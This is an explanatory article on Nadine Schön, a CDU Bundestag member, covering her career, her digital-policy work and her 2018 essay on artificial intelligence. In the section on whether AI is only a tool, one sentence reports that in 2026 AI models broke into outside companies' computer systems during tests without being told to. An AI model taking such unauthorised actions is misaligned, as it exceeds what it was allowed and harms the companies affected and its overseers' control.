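# Nadine Schön: career, digital policy and views on artificial intelligence

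## Who is Nadine Schön, and which offices did she hold?

Nadine Schön (born Nadine Müller in Lebach on 5 June 1983) is a German politician of the Christian Democratic Union (CDU) from the Saarland, a small state on the French border. She sat in the Bundestag, the German federal parliament, from October 2009 until 2025. From 2014 she was also a deputy leader of the CDU/CSU group, the joint parliamentary group of the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the Christian Social Union (CSU). In that role she was responsible for digital policy and, until late 2021, family policy. She never held a government post, so any influence she had on German technology policy came through her work in parliament and her party.

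Schön is mentioned in AI policy mainly because of her digital brief. After ChatGPT had made AI a subject of general conversation, the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's magazine, *Fraktion direkt* (2023), published an interview with her on what the technology could do and what worried her about it. She is also mentioned in connection with the AI Enquete Commission, which studied artificial intelligence for the Bundestag from September 2018 to autumn 2020, but *Beruflicher Werdegang* (2026), the CV of fellow CDU politician Ronja Kemmer, lists Kemmer as the group's lead member throughout. Since leaving parliament, Schön has co-chaired a federal expert commission on protecting children and young people online.

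### Seats, groups and commissions

Schön was a member of the German Bundestag in four terms, the 17th to the 20th. Voters elect the Bundestag for four years, but the 20th term ended some months early.

Each voter has two votes. The first goes to a candidate in the voter's constituency, and under the rules that applied at all of Schön's elections to the Bundestag, the candidate with the most first votes won the seat. The second goes to a party's list of candidates for the federal state and determines how many seats the party gets overall. Many politicians stand both ways, because a good place on the list can get them into parliament even if they lose the constituency. If a member dies or gives up a seat, the next candidate on the party's state list normally takes it. List members have the same rights in parliament as constituency members.

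Once elected, members of a party form a parliamentary group. According to the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's account of its own organisation (2010), a group must contain at least five percent of the members of parliament, and if it includes several parties, they may not compete with each other in any state. The CDU and the CSU meet the second condition because the CSU stands only in Bavaria and the CDU only in the other states. At the time, their group had 239 of the 622 seats. It divided its work among 21 working groups. Above these were nine deputy leaders, each responsible for particular fields and, on average, two or three working groups.

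A deputy leader can decide less than the title suggests. Under the CDU/CSU-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeitsordnung der CDU/CSU-Fraktion im Deutschen Bundestag* (2018), the group's rules of procedure, the deputies belong to the executive, together with the group's chair, the parliamentary managers, the legal officers and a speaker for the CDU's state groups. The executive runs daily business and prepares the group's meetings. During a plenary sitting, the chair, a deputy or a manager is in charge of the group's affairs on the floor. But the assembly of all members decides the group's policy, the number of deputies and the fields they cover. The chair of the relevant working group is the official spokesperson on a subject, and any other member must ask the spokesperson before making a statement on it for the group. A deputy leader therefore coordinates and has an early say in almost everything,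 but an opinion Schön gave in an interview was not a decision of the CDU/CSU group.

An Enquete commission is a temporary body in which members of the Bundestag and outside experts study a broad question. It makes recommendations but cannot pass laws. In her 2018 essay *Künstliche Intelligenz*, Schön wrote that the purpose of the AI Enquete Commission was to work out concrete proposals for political decision-makers with the help of experts.

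### From the Saarland to Berlin

Schön studied law. The Bundestag lists her degree as Diplom-Juristin, according to the copy of its master data kept by OpenSanctions, a database of people in public office. German universities give this title to graduates who have passed the first of the two state examinations in law. Judges and practising lawyers must also pass the second, which follows about two years of practical training. OpenSanctions also lists Heidelberg and Saarland University as her places of study, but this information comes from Wikidata, which volunteers edit, rather than from the Bundestag.

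Schön was 21 when she won a seat in the Landtag, the Saarland's state parliament, on 5 September 2004. A German law course usually takes four years or more, so she was probably still a student for part of her time there. She spoke for the CDU's parliamentary group on higher education and research. She used the name Nadine Müller until about 2010, so records from those years are best searched under that name.

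In the federal election of September 2009 she won the constituency of St. Wendel. She took her seat in the Bundestag on 27 October and left the Landtag on 10 November, so she belonged to both parliaments for two weeks. In her first term she sat on the committee for economic affairs and technology and the committee for family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth. She was her parliamentary group's rapporteur, the member who follows a subject in detail for colleagues, on gender equality and on the recognition of foreign qualifications. None of this work was on AI, and most of it was not digital policy either. Her committee work does explain why she took on two seemingly unrelated fields in the next term, since each corresponds to one of the committees.

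### Deputy group leader

She won St. Wendel again in 2013 and 2017. After the 2013 election she took part in the coalition talks on digital policy. In 2014, at about thirty, she became a deputy group leader responsible for digital policy, family affairs, senior citizens, women and youth.

The best evidence for how long she kept the post is the Deutscher Bundestag's *Vorstände der Fraktionen und Gruppen* (2026), a chapter of the parliament's data handbook that lists each group's leadership by term. It lists Schön among the CDU/CSU group's deputy leaders in 2013–17, 2017–21 and 2021–25. The handbook prints a date beside the name of anyone who joined or left during a term. Schön's name has no such date, which means she served from the start of the 2013–17 term to the end of the 2021–25 term. None of the other deputy leaders in the first line-up of 2013–17 was still in the post in 2021–25.

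She worked under three group chairs in that time. Volker Kauder led the group until September 2018, when its members elected Ralph Brinkhaus in his place, and Friedrich Merz followed in February 2022. The change of government in December 2021 probably mattered more for her work than the changes of chair. Until then the group supported Angela Merkel's governments, and a deputy leader could help to shape bills that had a majority behind them. Afterwards the group was in opposition to a coalition of Social Democrats, Greens and Free Democrats, so she could criticise and make proposals but no longer had a majority to pass them.

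After the 2017 election, Schön also succeeded Peter Altmaier, then one of Merkel's ministers, as chair of the Saarland's CDU members in the Bundestag. There were very few of them, as the state has only four constituencies. Such chairs may join in the discussions of the parliamentary group's board, but Schön was already a full member of the board as a deputy leader. In December 2018 she was one of seven people who presided over the CDU's national party conference in Hamburg, where the delegates chose Annegret Kramp-Karrenbauer, a former premier of the Saarland, as party leader.

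She also held several unpaid or advisory seats linked to her digital and social policy portfolio, none of which gave her a vote on legislation. She was on the advisory board of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecommunications, post, railways and energy networks. She joined the central committee of the German Association for Public and Private Welfare in 2017 and the board of trustees of the German Foundation for Active Citizenship and Volunteering in 2020.

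She did not always follow her group's line while in its leadership. In June 2017 she voted for same-sex marriage, an issue close to her family policy brief, against the majority of the group. In April 2020 she and some fifty other members, a minority of the group, signed a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for the European Union to take in children from migrant camps in Greece.

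### Defeat and return in 2021

The federal election of 26 September 2021 went badly for the CDU and for Schön. She had wanted Markus Söder, the CSU leader, as the two parties' candidate for chancellor, but Armin Laschet of the CDU ran instead. She lost the St. Wendel constituency and was too low on the Saarland list to return to the Bundestag. About two weeks later Kramp-Karrenbauer, by then defence minister, gave up her newly won seat, and Schön moved up the list into the Bundestag.

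Schön represented St. Wendel for her first three terms and held a list seat for the Saarland from 2021, although some short biographies have her representing St. Wendel from 2009 to 2025. The official record also suggests that Kramp-Karrenbauer stepped aside before becoming a member of the new Bundestag, although she is often said to have resigned from it. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Personelle Veränderungen im Laufe einer Wahlperiode* (2025) lists all members who gave up a seat or died during a term, and their successors. For 2021–25 it includes another Saarlander, the Social Democrat Heiko Maas, whose seat passed to Emily Vontz at the turn of 2022 to 2023, but neither Kramp-Karrenbauer nor Schön. This is probably because, under German electoral law, election winners become members only when the new Bundestag first meets. It met on 26 October, more than two weeks after Kramp-Karrenbauer stepped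 aside, and Schön was a member from that first day. Because the old Bundestag stays in office until the new one meets, Schön's membership was continuous from 2009 to 2025.

(Kramp-Karrenbauer had first entered the Bundestag in a similar way. The same list has the future minister taking over a seat on 1 March 1998, the day after Klaus Töpfer gave it up to run the United Nations Environment Programme.)

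Laschet's defeat also opened a contest for the CDU leadership, and for the first time the party let its members vote on it. Schön backed Helge Braun, who had been Merkel's chief of staff and whom she knew from the 2018 coalition talks on digital policy. On 22 November 2021 Braun presented her as part of his team of three. Friedrich Merz won the members' vote in December and became leader of the party in January 2022 and of the CDU/CSU group a few weeks later. Schön nevertheless remained one of the group's twelve deputy leaders for the rest of the term.

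### The last term

Her portfolio had changed by then. The handbook names the deputies without their fields, but Dorothee Bär's biography on the Deutscher Bundestag website lists Bär, a CSU politician, as deputy leader for family and culture from December 2021. Family policy had therefore passed from Schön to Bär, who had spent the previous three and a half years as the federal government's commissioner for digitalisation. Schön kept technology, and in the March 2023 interview, which introduces her as deputy leader, she answers questions on AI in schools, research funding and the EU's AI legislation, which was then under negotiation.

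In July 2024 Schön announced that she would not stand again. She left the Bundestag and ceased to be deputy group leader when the newly elected Bundestag met in March 2025. Most of the group's old leadership stayed on until May 2025, and the Deutscher Bundestag lists all her fellow deputies for those weeks except Hermann Gröhe. Ronja Kemmer then took over the digital brief, along with research, technology, space and the modernisation of the state. Kemmer dates the start of that job to April 2025, while the handbook lists the new team from May 2025 and gives 21 May 2026 as the date Kemmer left it.

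## What did she do in digital policy?

Schön worked on digital policy before the CDU/CSU group gave her the brief. She was a substitute member of the Bundestag's Enquete commission on the internet and digital society, which ran from 2010 to 2013. Much of the commission's work took place in project groups, where some substitutes could vote. The membership list in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Wirtschaft, Arbeit, Green IT* shows that she had a vote in the group on the economy, work and energy-saving computing. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Projektgruppe Zugang, Struktur und Sicherheit im Netz* lists her as a voting member of the group on internet access and security.

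Most of her later work went into texts that many people wrote or signed, so it is often hard to tell which ideas were hers.

### The coalition talks of 2013 and 2018

German parties that want to govern together first negotiate a written programme. Working groups draft it subject by subject, and the party leaders then combine and shorten the drafts. Each group brings together members of parties that have just campaigned against each other, and they publish no record of who proposed what.

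In the 2013 coalition talks, digital policy got only a subgroup, which the parties placed under culture. Beckedahl (2013), a blogger on internet policy who had sat with Schön in one of the Enquete project groups, reported that this drew mockery on Twitter. He expected Dorothee Bär of the CSU and Brigitte Zypries of the Social Democrats (SPD) to lead the subgroup. In its agreed text, *Digitale Agenda für Deutschland 2013-2017*, the subgroup (UAG Digitale Agenda) promised one digital agenda for all ministries and fast, neutral internet access for everyone. The coalition agreement of December 2013 set a target of at least 50 megabits per second in every part of Germany by 2018, according to *Vergleich*, a side-by-side comparison of the agreement with the government's later Digital Agenda. Germany missed that target, and Schön had to answer for such targets in 2022 when she criticised the next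 government's plans.

The Bundestag set up a committee for the Digital Agenda in early 2014. The member list in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss Digitale Agenda* (2014) shows Schön as a substitute in March of that year, and the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ausschuss Digitale Agenda* (2015) shows that she was still one in December 2015. Substitutes vote only when a full member is missing, but a deputy group leader, as Schön was, steers the members who do the committee work.

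By 2018, digital policy had a full working group in the coalition talks. Schön was one of its six CDU negotiators, alongside Helge Braun and Thomas Heilmann, and she also negotiated family policy in another group. One result of the talks was a plan for a European "innovation board", meant to keep data protection law open to new technology. Two years later, the CDU/CSU parliamentary group was still asking the government to set up the board.

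### *Neustaat* and the complexity trap

Schön's most substantial publication is *Neustaat* ("new state"), a book on reforming the state. In it, Schön and the Berlin CDU politician Heilmann present 103 proposals on subjects from pensions to cloud services for schools (Heilmann and Schön, 2020). The cover credits 64 members of parliament and experts, so Schön put her name to the proposals but did not necessarily come up with each one.

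The book came out of the CDU/CSU group. Ralph Brinkhaus, then its chair, explains in the preface that the group had experimented with project groups that cut across its usual working groups. Heilmann and Schön were in the one on the future and innovation. They had been meeting officials and other experts since early 2019, and were still writing when they had to switch to video calls because of the pandemic.

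In the opening chapter of *Neustaat*, Heilmann and Schön argue that the German state is in a "complexity trap". Each new task brings new rules and more offices to consult. Most of the rules originally had a sensible purpose, but together they slow decisions so much that projects fail. Officials then lose confidence and citizens lose trust, which makes the next task harder. They predict that a state unable to perform will lose first its competence, then trust and finally its power.

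Their best example is the main customs office in Itzehoe, a town in Schleswig-Holstein. The federal government recognised in December 2014 that it needed an extension for offices and storage space. The official timetable had the building work ending in January 2025, ten years and one month later, assuming no delays.

Heilmann and Schön attribute the slow building to the procedure, which involved too many offices and too many handovers between them. They say the usual explanations do not apply, because nobody opposed the project, it did not affect nature conservation and the site posed no difficulties.

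This argument by elimination leaves out at least one possible cause of the delay. A timetable shows how long the project took, but doesn't show how much of the decade was spent waiting for signatures and how much waiting for money or for more urgent buildings to go first. A breakdown of the steps and a comparison with similar buildings elsewhere would strengthen the case. Still, ten years for an undisputed extension is hard to defend, whatever the cause.

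A second example involves German workplace rules that protect pregnant employees against harm to the amniotic fluid. The army's procurement staff applied them to the inside of the Puma, an armoured fighting vehicle, which Heilmann and Schön say added millions to its development cost. The problem here was two reasonable aims that nobody was willing to weigh against each other, rather than the number of offices. Heilmann and Schön blame a misreading of the rule and a failure to use the discretion it allowed. In a survey they cite, 40 percent of public employees said they often face demands that are hard to reconcile.

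These two faults need different remedies. Fewer handovers would have helped in Itzehoe, but not with the Puma, where someone needed the authority, and perhaps the nerve, to decide that a rule did not fit.

Heilmann and Schön argue that politicians must change first, because they write the laws and design the procedures. They do not blame the officials. They criticise *Mitzeichnung*, the rule that every unit with a stake in a document must sign it. German authorities made it compulsory in the early nineteenth century to end the disorder among Prussian offices, but Heilmann and Schön now consider it a corset. They think the state has to change more in the next ten years than in the previous seventy. Their goal is a "learning state" that tests what it does and corrects itself.

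An obvious objection to the book is that the CDU had led the federal government for almost fifteen years when it appeared. Heilmann and Schön partly accept this by stating on the cover that the contributors are starting with themselves, but in their opening chapter they criticize procedures much more harshly than any particular minister or law.

### Data, digital money and AI

In the preface, Brinkhaus highlights proposals for a data auditor, a blockchain-based euro and a right for people to take their digital data with them. He expected some of the book's ideas to have majority support already and others to meet objections.

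The German word for the first, *Datenwirtschaftsprüfer*, plays on the name for the accountants who certify company accounts. The CDU/CSU-Fraktion's *Datenstrategie der Bundesregierung* (2020), which the group adopted on 26 May 2020, at about the time the book came out, contains a very similar scheme. A state-certified auditing body would examine how companies above a certain size handle data. Companies that passed would receive an attestation that data protection authorities would have to respect. The group saw that companies can get different readings of the same European law because Germany has a separate data protection authority in each federal state. Small firms without a legal department may then decide to leave their data unused.

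The analogy with accounting also shows the scheme's weakness. The payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020, although auditors had approved its accounts for years. An attestation that binds the authorities is only as reliable as the auditor who issues it, and the group did not say who would be responsible for a wrong one.

The auditor was part of a larger change that the group wanted in data protection. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need for a stated purpose. The group wanted to replace this principle of minimisation with *Datensorgfalt*, or care in handling data. It argued that data can be reused without limit, so a society that collects little of it gives up medical research, better public services and new businesses. Defenders of minimisation can answer that only uncollected data is safe from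 theft and misuse. The group came close to conceding this. It praised synthetic data (artificial records that imitate the patterns of real ones without identifying anyone) partly because it allows research with less personal data. Germany could not have made the change alone, because the GDPR is EU law.

As deputy leader Schön had to represent this decision, but that does not make her its author. The same goes for the group's other positions in the paper, some of which touch fields she worked on:

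- Start-ups should get room to test ideas, through clauses in every law that allow experiments.
- Children should learn programming languages from primary school, and the states' school platforms should be able to exchange material.
- Researchers should have easier access to pupils' data under pseudonyms, to find out which teaching methods work.

The GDPR has partly provided the right to take data along since 2018, by letting people obtain the personal data they gave a company and move it to a competitor. This right is of little use if the large platforms make moving difficult, so the group wanted the Federal Cartel Office to be able to stop the most powerful platforms from doing so. The Bundestag gave the office such a power in January 2021, though the economics ministry had drafted it before either the book or the group's paper appeared. The EU's Digital Markets Act has since gone further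 by requiring the largest platforms to let users move their data continuously.

The blockchain-based euro appears in a chapter on what the authors call a struggle over the monetary standard. A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers keep jointly, so no single bank or company controls it. The idea had some urgency in 2020, a year after Facebook announced its own currency. By 2022 the group was making a more cautious demand, which no longer mentioned blockchain. It wanted a digital euro alongside cash that would not push out the banks or endanger financial stability. The European Central Bank has worked on a digital euro since 2021 but has not issued one.

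AI also has a chapter, whose heading means roughly "without AI we get knocked out" and plays on the German abbreviations for AI (KI) and knockout (K.O.). The subheading refers to ways out of a "European dilemma". The group's data paper contains little on AI except a call to use its opportunities in digital education.

### In opposition

From 2021 Schön was again a substitute member of the committee for digital affairs. On 20 September 2022 her parliamentary group, the CDU/CSU-Fraktion, tabled a motion on digital strategy, *Stillstand und unklare Zuständigkeiten in der Digitalpolitik beenden* (2022), with thirty demands. Friedrich Merz and Alexander Dobrindt signed it for the group. Schön's name is not on it, but she was the group's first speaker when the Bundestag debated it two days later.

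The motion was a response to the digital strategy of Volker Wissing of the liberal Free Democrats (FDP), the minister for digital affairs and transport. The group's main complaint was that nobody was in charge, because three ministries shared the lead on data strategy, and the chancellery and four ministries shared it on digital identities. The group wanted a proper digital ministry with its own budget and a "digital TÜV", named after Germany's vehicle inspection. Before parliament debated a law, the digital TÜV would check whether authorities could carry it out digitally. For start-ups, the group asked for faster digital registration, easier access to public contracts and simpler rules for giving employees shares. On the EU's AI regulation, then under negotiation, it wanted the government to take a single position and argue for rules that favour innovation.

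Schön's own speech, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Stenografischer Bericht* (2022), focused more on aims than on who was in charge. Wissing had been saying he would rather lay fibre-optic cable than lose himself in visions such as air taxis. Schön asked how anyone could present a strategy without defining where it should lead. She argued that digital policy also has an economic, a social and a security side, and in recent months a geostrategic one. She said a company would put milestones and measurable figures in its strategy, whereas Wissing's targets were so low that he could hardly miss them. Experts had told a hearing that same week that he would easily meet his target for fast connections by 2025. He wanted to move Germany from 13th place to 10th in a European ranking of digital progress.

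Carina Konrad of the FDP interrupted to ask why, if these targets were so easy, Schön's side had not reached them while it was in government.

Schön did not really answer Konrad's question about the record of the previous sixteen years, which included the missed broadband target of 2018. Instead, she returned to the text of the strategy and listed goals for which the government gave no figure or date, such as more women in digital jobs, more skilled workers and more digital technology on farms. This was fair criticism of the strategy, and the kind of point a monitoring office would make.

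Her next point, about reform of the state, was stronger. The governing parties had called this reform the key to a more capable country in their own coalition agreement, but Schön found hardly anything about it in the strategy apart from a digital identity card, which she supported. Otherwise, she thought the government was mostly continuing what its predecessor had begun.

On 21 June 2023, nine months after the debate, the digital committee recommended that the Bundestag reject the motion. Only the CDU/CSU members voted for it, while the Left abstained. The committee's report, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Digitales* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2023), lists Marc Biadacz, not Schön, as the CDU/CSU group's rapporteur. The SPD doubted that the group cared much about a motion it had left untouched for so long, and found it strange that a party preaching thrift wanted a new ministry.

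The Greens' objection was more damaging to the argument of *Neustaat*. The Online Access Act of 2017 required authorities to offer their services online by the end of 2022. The Greens cited the federal audit office's finding that the government of the day had failed to define the necessary standards, and they blamed this for the slow progress since. The Left made the same complaint. *Neustaat* has a chapter on common standards, so Heilmann and Schön evidently saw their importance by 2020, but the CDU/CSU had been in government when parliament passed the law without them.

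### The working group of March 2025

Schön's last work on digital policy in the Bundestag was another coalition negotiation. After the February 2025 election, the CDU/CSU and the SPD set up a working group, AG 3 Digitales (2025), which finished its paper on 19 March, days before she left parliament. The paper has nine short parts, each beginning with the names of the negotiators responsible for it, and Schön is named in two.

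One, which she shared with five others, is on digital skills. The negotiators planned a campaign to teach these skills to people of all ages, partly to defend against disinformation. They also wanted assistants based on generative AI, the technology behind ChatGPT, to help citizens use online public services.

The other part, on digital sovereignty and public administration, is the longest in the paper and much closer to her earlier work. The negotiators wanted a common set of software building blocks for federal, state and local government, the "Deutschland-Stack", and a compulsory online account for every citizen. Authorities would no longer ask people for data that another office already holds or insist on signed paper forms. Draft laws would go through a test of whether they work in practice, much like the "digital TÜV" of 2022. The coalition agreement of April 2025 included both the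 Deutschland-Stack and the citizen account. Five other negotiators shared responsibility for this part, including Kristina Sinemus, Hesse's digital minister, so its resemblance to *Neustaat* is some evidence, but not proof, that Schön supplied the ideas.

Other negotiators handled the part on AI, in which the parties agreed to seek a looser version of the EU's AI law, and the plan for compulsory age checks on social media. Schön took up the subject of age checks after leaving parliament.

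Sinemus and Armand Zorn of the SPD handled the new digital ministry. Heilmann and Schön had devoted a chapter of *Neustaat* to a "completely rethought" digital ministry built from scratch, so Schön had supported the idea in print for five years. The far-right AfD also supported a digital ministry in the 2023 committee debate, and the SPD, which had objected to the cost, came to support it in the coalition talks. The CDU's Karsten Wildberger has run the ministry since May 2025, according to heise online's *Federal Digital Minister*. Its remit covers both digital policy and modernising the state, and the CDU/CSU group's spokesperson on both is Ralph Brinkhaus, who wrote the preface to *Neustaat*. Asked in the Börsen-Zeitung's *Europe and Germany need to work on their digital and technological sovereignty* whether the German state was resilient enough, Brinkhaus said it clearly was not, and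 blamed complicated rules and slow planning and approval.

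## What has she said about AI, and what was her part in the Bundestag's AI commission?

Schön had no background in AI. She came to it through her digital policy portfolio, where it had become the main topic by 2018. She was then also a substitute on the Bundestag's committee for education, research and technology assessment, which may be why she gave so much space to schools and research institutes in her writing.

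Schön set out her views on AI in the essay *Künstliche Intelligenz: Die Macht erwacht?*, which she seems to have written around May 2018. The subtitle, roughly "the force awakens?", refers to the *Star Wars* film, though *Macht* is also the ordinary German word for power. The essay is for general readers and lists two press articles as its only sources. It is more useful as a guide to what a leading digital politician wanted to do about AI than as an account of the technology.

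### What she expected of AI

Schön begins with Sophia, a robot with a human-like face that greeted guests at the Munich Security Conference in early 2018, smiling, moving its lips and answering questions. Funding for AI research fell after the disappointments of the 1970s, but Schön declares this "AI winter" over. She explains that older programs followed fixed steps, while the new systems learn and can increasingly apply what they have learned to new situations. Most people already used AI without noticing, for instance in Apple's Siri or Google's translator.

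She nevertheless writes that AI with human-like abilities remains a dream of the future, but gives no reasons or timescale. This was the usual view at the time, both in her party and outside it. Schröder and Röspel (2020), a trade unionist and a Social Democrat who both sat on the AI Enquete Commission, compiled extracts from its final report. In one, the commission calls such AI very unlikely in the short or medium term and says it will therefore concentrate on systems already in use or realistic within a few years.

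Elsewhere in the essay Schön is less sure of the future, writing that nobody can draw up a blueprint for the next ten years, that where AI will go is completely open, and that breakthroughs will come at ever shorter intervals. These remarks have held up better than her unqualified "remains". By late 2026 AI systems often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades.

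She also says Germany talks too much about the dangers of AI. She takes people's unease seriously. They wonder, she says, whether they can keep up, whether a machine will replace them at work, and how much they will still decide for themselves. Some fear that self-driving cars could make life-and-death decisions or that robots could replace nurses. But she thinks dwelling on the dangers keeps people from seeing the benefits, which she calls enormous. She says AI could, for example, time traffic lights better, ease doctors' workload by spotting cancer in X-ray and MRI images, and help farmers get more from each hectare.

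The examples show that a country could lose something by being slow to adopt AI, but not that talk about dangers slows adoption. A shortage of capital or skilled staff could also slow it, and later in the essay Schön says she wants to remedy both.

### Is AI only a tool?

Schön argues that AI is always a tool and that the evil comes from the people who use it, not from the devices. She sees a risk that AI learns to discriminate, or that people misuse it or use it to influence opinion.

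Deepfakes, one of her two examples, fit the argument well. Someone uses an app to put another person's face into a video. The app does what its user wants, so a user who makes a deepfake to humiliate a classmate is to blame. Schön was particularly worried about cyberbullying.

Her other example is Beauty.ai, a beauty contest in which software chose the winners. Most of them were white, and only a few looked Asian or had dark skin. The developer admitted that the software had been trained on too few pictures of non-white people. It discriminated even though nobody had bad intentions and people used it as intended.

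Schön could reply that a person still made the mistake. She writes in her conclusion that the quality of AI depends on its data and on the people who influence it, which would include developers. This makes the claim easier to defend, since people build every machine, but it also changes what follows from it. Laws against misuse don't help when nobody misused anything, so someone has to check the system before others rely on it. Schön mostly defers on this to the Data Ethics Commission, an expert panel that the coalition had agreed to set up. The panel would have a year to propose ethical guidelines for handling data and ways of supervising them.

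The strongest passage on risk comes near the end of the essay, where Schön writes that when a system learns from large amounts of data, people cannot always trace how it reached a decision. She adds that as more systems decide independently, their makers and users will come under more pressure to justify, or at least explain, the results, especially when even the developers cannot follow them. This is a good point, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea of a mere tool, which people can answer for because they know roughly what it will do.

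The AI Enquete Commission later made the same point on legal grounds. German courts must be able to review what the state does, so where an official has discretion, the court needs to know the reasons for the decision. In the extracts from Schröder and Röspel, the commission concludes that authorities cannot leave such decisions to a system that remains a black box.

More recent events also count against the tool argument. In 2026 several AI developers reported that their models had broken into outside companies' computer systems during tests, although nobody had told them to attack real companies.

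Schön does not discuss loss of control over AI, in which systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them and those people cannot stop them. She comes closest when she describes AlphaGo Zero, a program by the London company DeepMind that taught itself the board game Go. It beat its predecessor, which had already defeated the world champion, by 100 games to nil, and its developers spoke of superhuman performance. Schön concludes that Germany must make AI a high priority in research and industrial policy if it wants to keep up.

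### What she wanted Germany to do

Schön's first remedy is a broad public dialogue about what AI means for society, the state and the economy, with the AI Enquete Commission intended as one place for it. She wants the dialogue to address people's worries, but she evidently also hopes it will make Germans more confident, since she has said they talk too much about dangers.

She has the same hope for education, which she calls the most important foundation. She says people should learn the basics of information technology and AI from kindergarten to retirement, so that some of the uncertainty never arises. She compares the education system to an ocean liner that turns slowly, and asks for "speedboats" of digital education. Better knowledge would probably ease some fears, such as those that come from films. It would do less for people who fear for their jobs, who might worry more after learning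 what the software can do.

Schön thinks Germany starts from a good position in AI research. The federal government had funded work on AI for over thirty years, and she describes the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence as the largest AI institute in the world. She wants results to reach the market quickly. To help start-ups, she wants a large national digital fund for the growth phase, a single office for the paperwork and a friendlier attitude to entrepreneurs, beginning at school. Most of this would help any young technology company, and the only measure she ties specifically to AI is making it easier to hire people from outside the EU.

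The essay discusses data more than any of these. Schön cites a forecast that the world would generate 163 zettabytes of data in 2025, ten times as much as in 2016, and concludes that AI will have enough to learn from. She also says that systems trained on poor data make unreliable decisions. The beauty contest shows why quality matters more than quantity, since a huge collection of pictures is little use if hardly anyone in it has dark skin.

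She saw no urgent need for a law on who owns the data that machines produce, because companies were settling this by contract. But she didn't want large firms to dictate terms to small ones. In 2023 the EU nevertheless passed the Data Act, which gives users of connected devices access to the data they generate and restricts unfair contract terms between companies.

Schön was more impatient about personal data. When the GDPR began to apply on 25 May 2018, she welcomed a single set of rules for Europe. She also liked that it provides for pseudonymisation, which replaces names with a code. But she thought the regulation was out of date almost as soon as it applied, since it took too little account of AI and blockchain. She wanted to start discussing a review at once because Brussels works slowly, but insisted that a review must not lower the level of protection. The group's later call to replace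 data minimisation is harder to reconcile with that condition.

Schön looked mainly to China and France for comparisons abroad. China wanted to lead the world market in AI by 2030 and was pooling private and military investment to do so. It also used "social scoring", which records and punishes bad behaviour. She described Chinese factories that fitted assembly-line workers with helmets with sensors meant to detect anger or depression. She did not expect Europeans to accept such practices in the foreseeable future, and she thought Europe could turn this into a strength by developing AI in line with its ethical principles and constitutional values.

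She puts this claim in three ways. She first says that ethics "can" become an advantage for Germany and Europe, later that China's lead in surveillance need not be a disadvantage for them, and towards the end that ethics is an advantage. The weakest version is easy to accept, but the strongest needs an explanation of how ethics would bring an advantage. Customers might pay more for AI they trust, for example, or rules might keep other products out of the European market. Schön doesn't offer an explanation. The AI Enquete Commission gave part of one two years later, when it argued that people have to trust AI before they will accept it, and that AI cannot succeed commercially until they do.

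Schön wanted Germany and France to combine their strategies and build a joint AI centre under public control. She gave no budget or location for it. President Emmanuel Macron had promised about 1.5 billion euros for research, and a new French institute for data science and AI had a budget of 180 million euros.

### How the AI Enquete Commission came about

Schön writes in the essay that "we" in parliament have decided to set up the commission. That "we" included her, since the executives of the CDU/CSU and SPD groups made the decision on 7 and 8 May 2018 and she belonged to the CDU/CSU executive as a deputy group leader.

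The text of the decision, CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag* (2018), also shares several passages with her essay almost word for word. They include the explanation of how learning systems differ from older programs and the sentence on concrete proposals for political decision-makers. Schön may have helped draft the decision or borrowed from it for the essay. Either way, these passages were the agreed position of two parliamentary groups as well as her own.

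The two executives went further than Schön in wanting the commission to consider how far human authority over decisions is indispensable, and what happens when AI comes into conflict with people because it decides faster or seems more rational. They also asked for a "balanced debate" that emphasizes the opportunities, which seems slightly contradictory.

In *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), Sören Bartol announced the Bundestag's vote on 28 June. He was a deputy leader of the SPD group, responsible for digital policy, and so Schön's counterpart in the coalition. By then the liberal FDP and the Left had joined the motion, and the commission's title had been broadened from AI's "economic potential" to its economic, social and ecological potential. The commission first met on 27 September, according to Röspel (2018) in *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz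 ein*.

### Her part in the commission

The commission had 19 members of the Bundestag and 19 outside experts, and did much of its work in six project groups. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists the members of each group in June 2020, and Schön was in none of them. Ronja Kemmer, the CDU/CSU's lead member, chaired the group on business and sat in the one on media. Kemmer also gave the CDU/CSU's closing remarks when the commission presented its results that September, according to the Bundestag's programme.

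Schön belonged to the commission in some capacity. The executive summary of its final report (Bundestag, 2020) lists her among the eight CDU/CSU politicians who signed two dissenting opinions.

She was most likely a substitute member of the commission. The project group list has seven experts under the CDU/CSU. Since politicians and experts had equal numbers of seats, the CDU/CSU probably had seven full seats for politicians too. The seven politicians who signed with Schön all worked in project groups, six of them in two groups each. In the first opinion, their names are also in alphabetical order, while Schön's comes after them, out of order.

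That opinion concerns data and the law. The majority wanted to preserve the GDPR's balance between data protection and innovation and leave its basic principles unchanged. Schön had called the regulation outdated two years earlier, and her group had just publicly opposed one of those principles, so this was probably where they disagreed.

The second opinion is about society and the media. The majority favoured a digital tax on the AI-based services of online platforms to preserve a variety of media, and this tax is the most likely reason for the dissent. Two experts on the CDU/CSU side, who had both worked in the project group on media, signed the first opinion but not this one.

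Schön's signature shows that she agreed with her colleagues on these points, but not that she wrote any of the text. Members also attached 71 dissenting opinions to the report of about 800 pages, according to Schröder and Röspel.

### What the commission found

The Bundestag had asked the commission to examine the effects of AI on society, the economy and the environment and to recommend what lawmakers should do. According to the Bundestag's summary, the commission's guiding idea was "human-centred" AI, which serves people's well-being and dignity and leaves them in control of their lives. The members thought Germany had little chance of shaping the technology alone and wanted a common European strategy, with much more money for research. They also recommended spaces where companies can test AI under real conditions and wanted the government to work for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous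 weapons.

The members were cautious about new laws. They thought existing authorities should supervise AI in their own sectors, and they saw no urgent need for special liability rules. They could not agree on whether to sort AI systems into general risk classes in advance, as the Data Ethics Commission had recommended.

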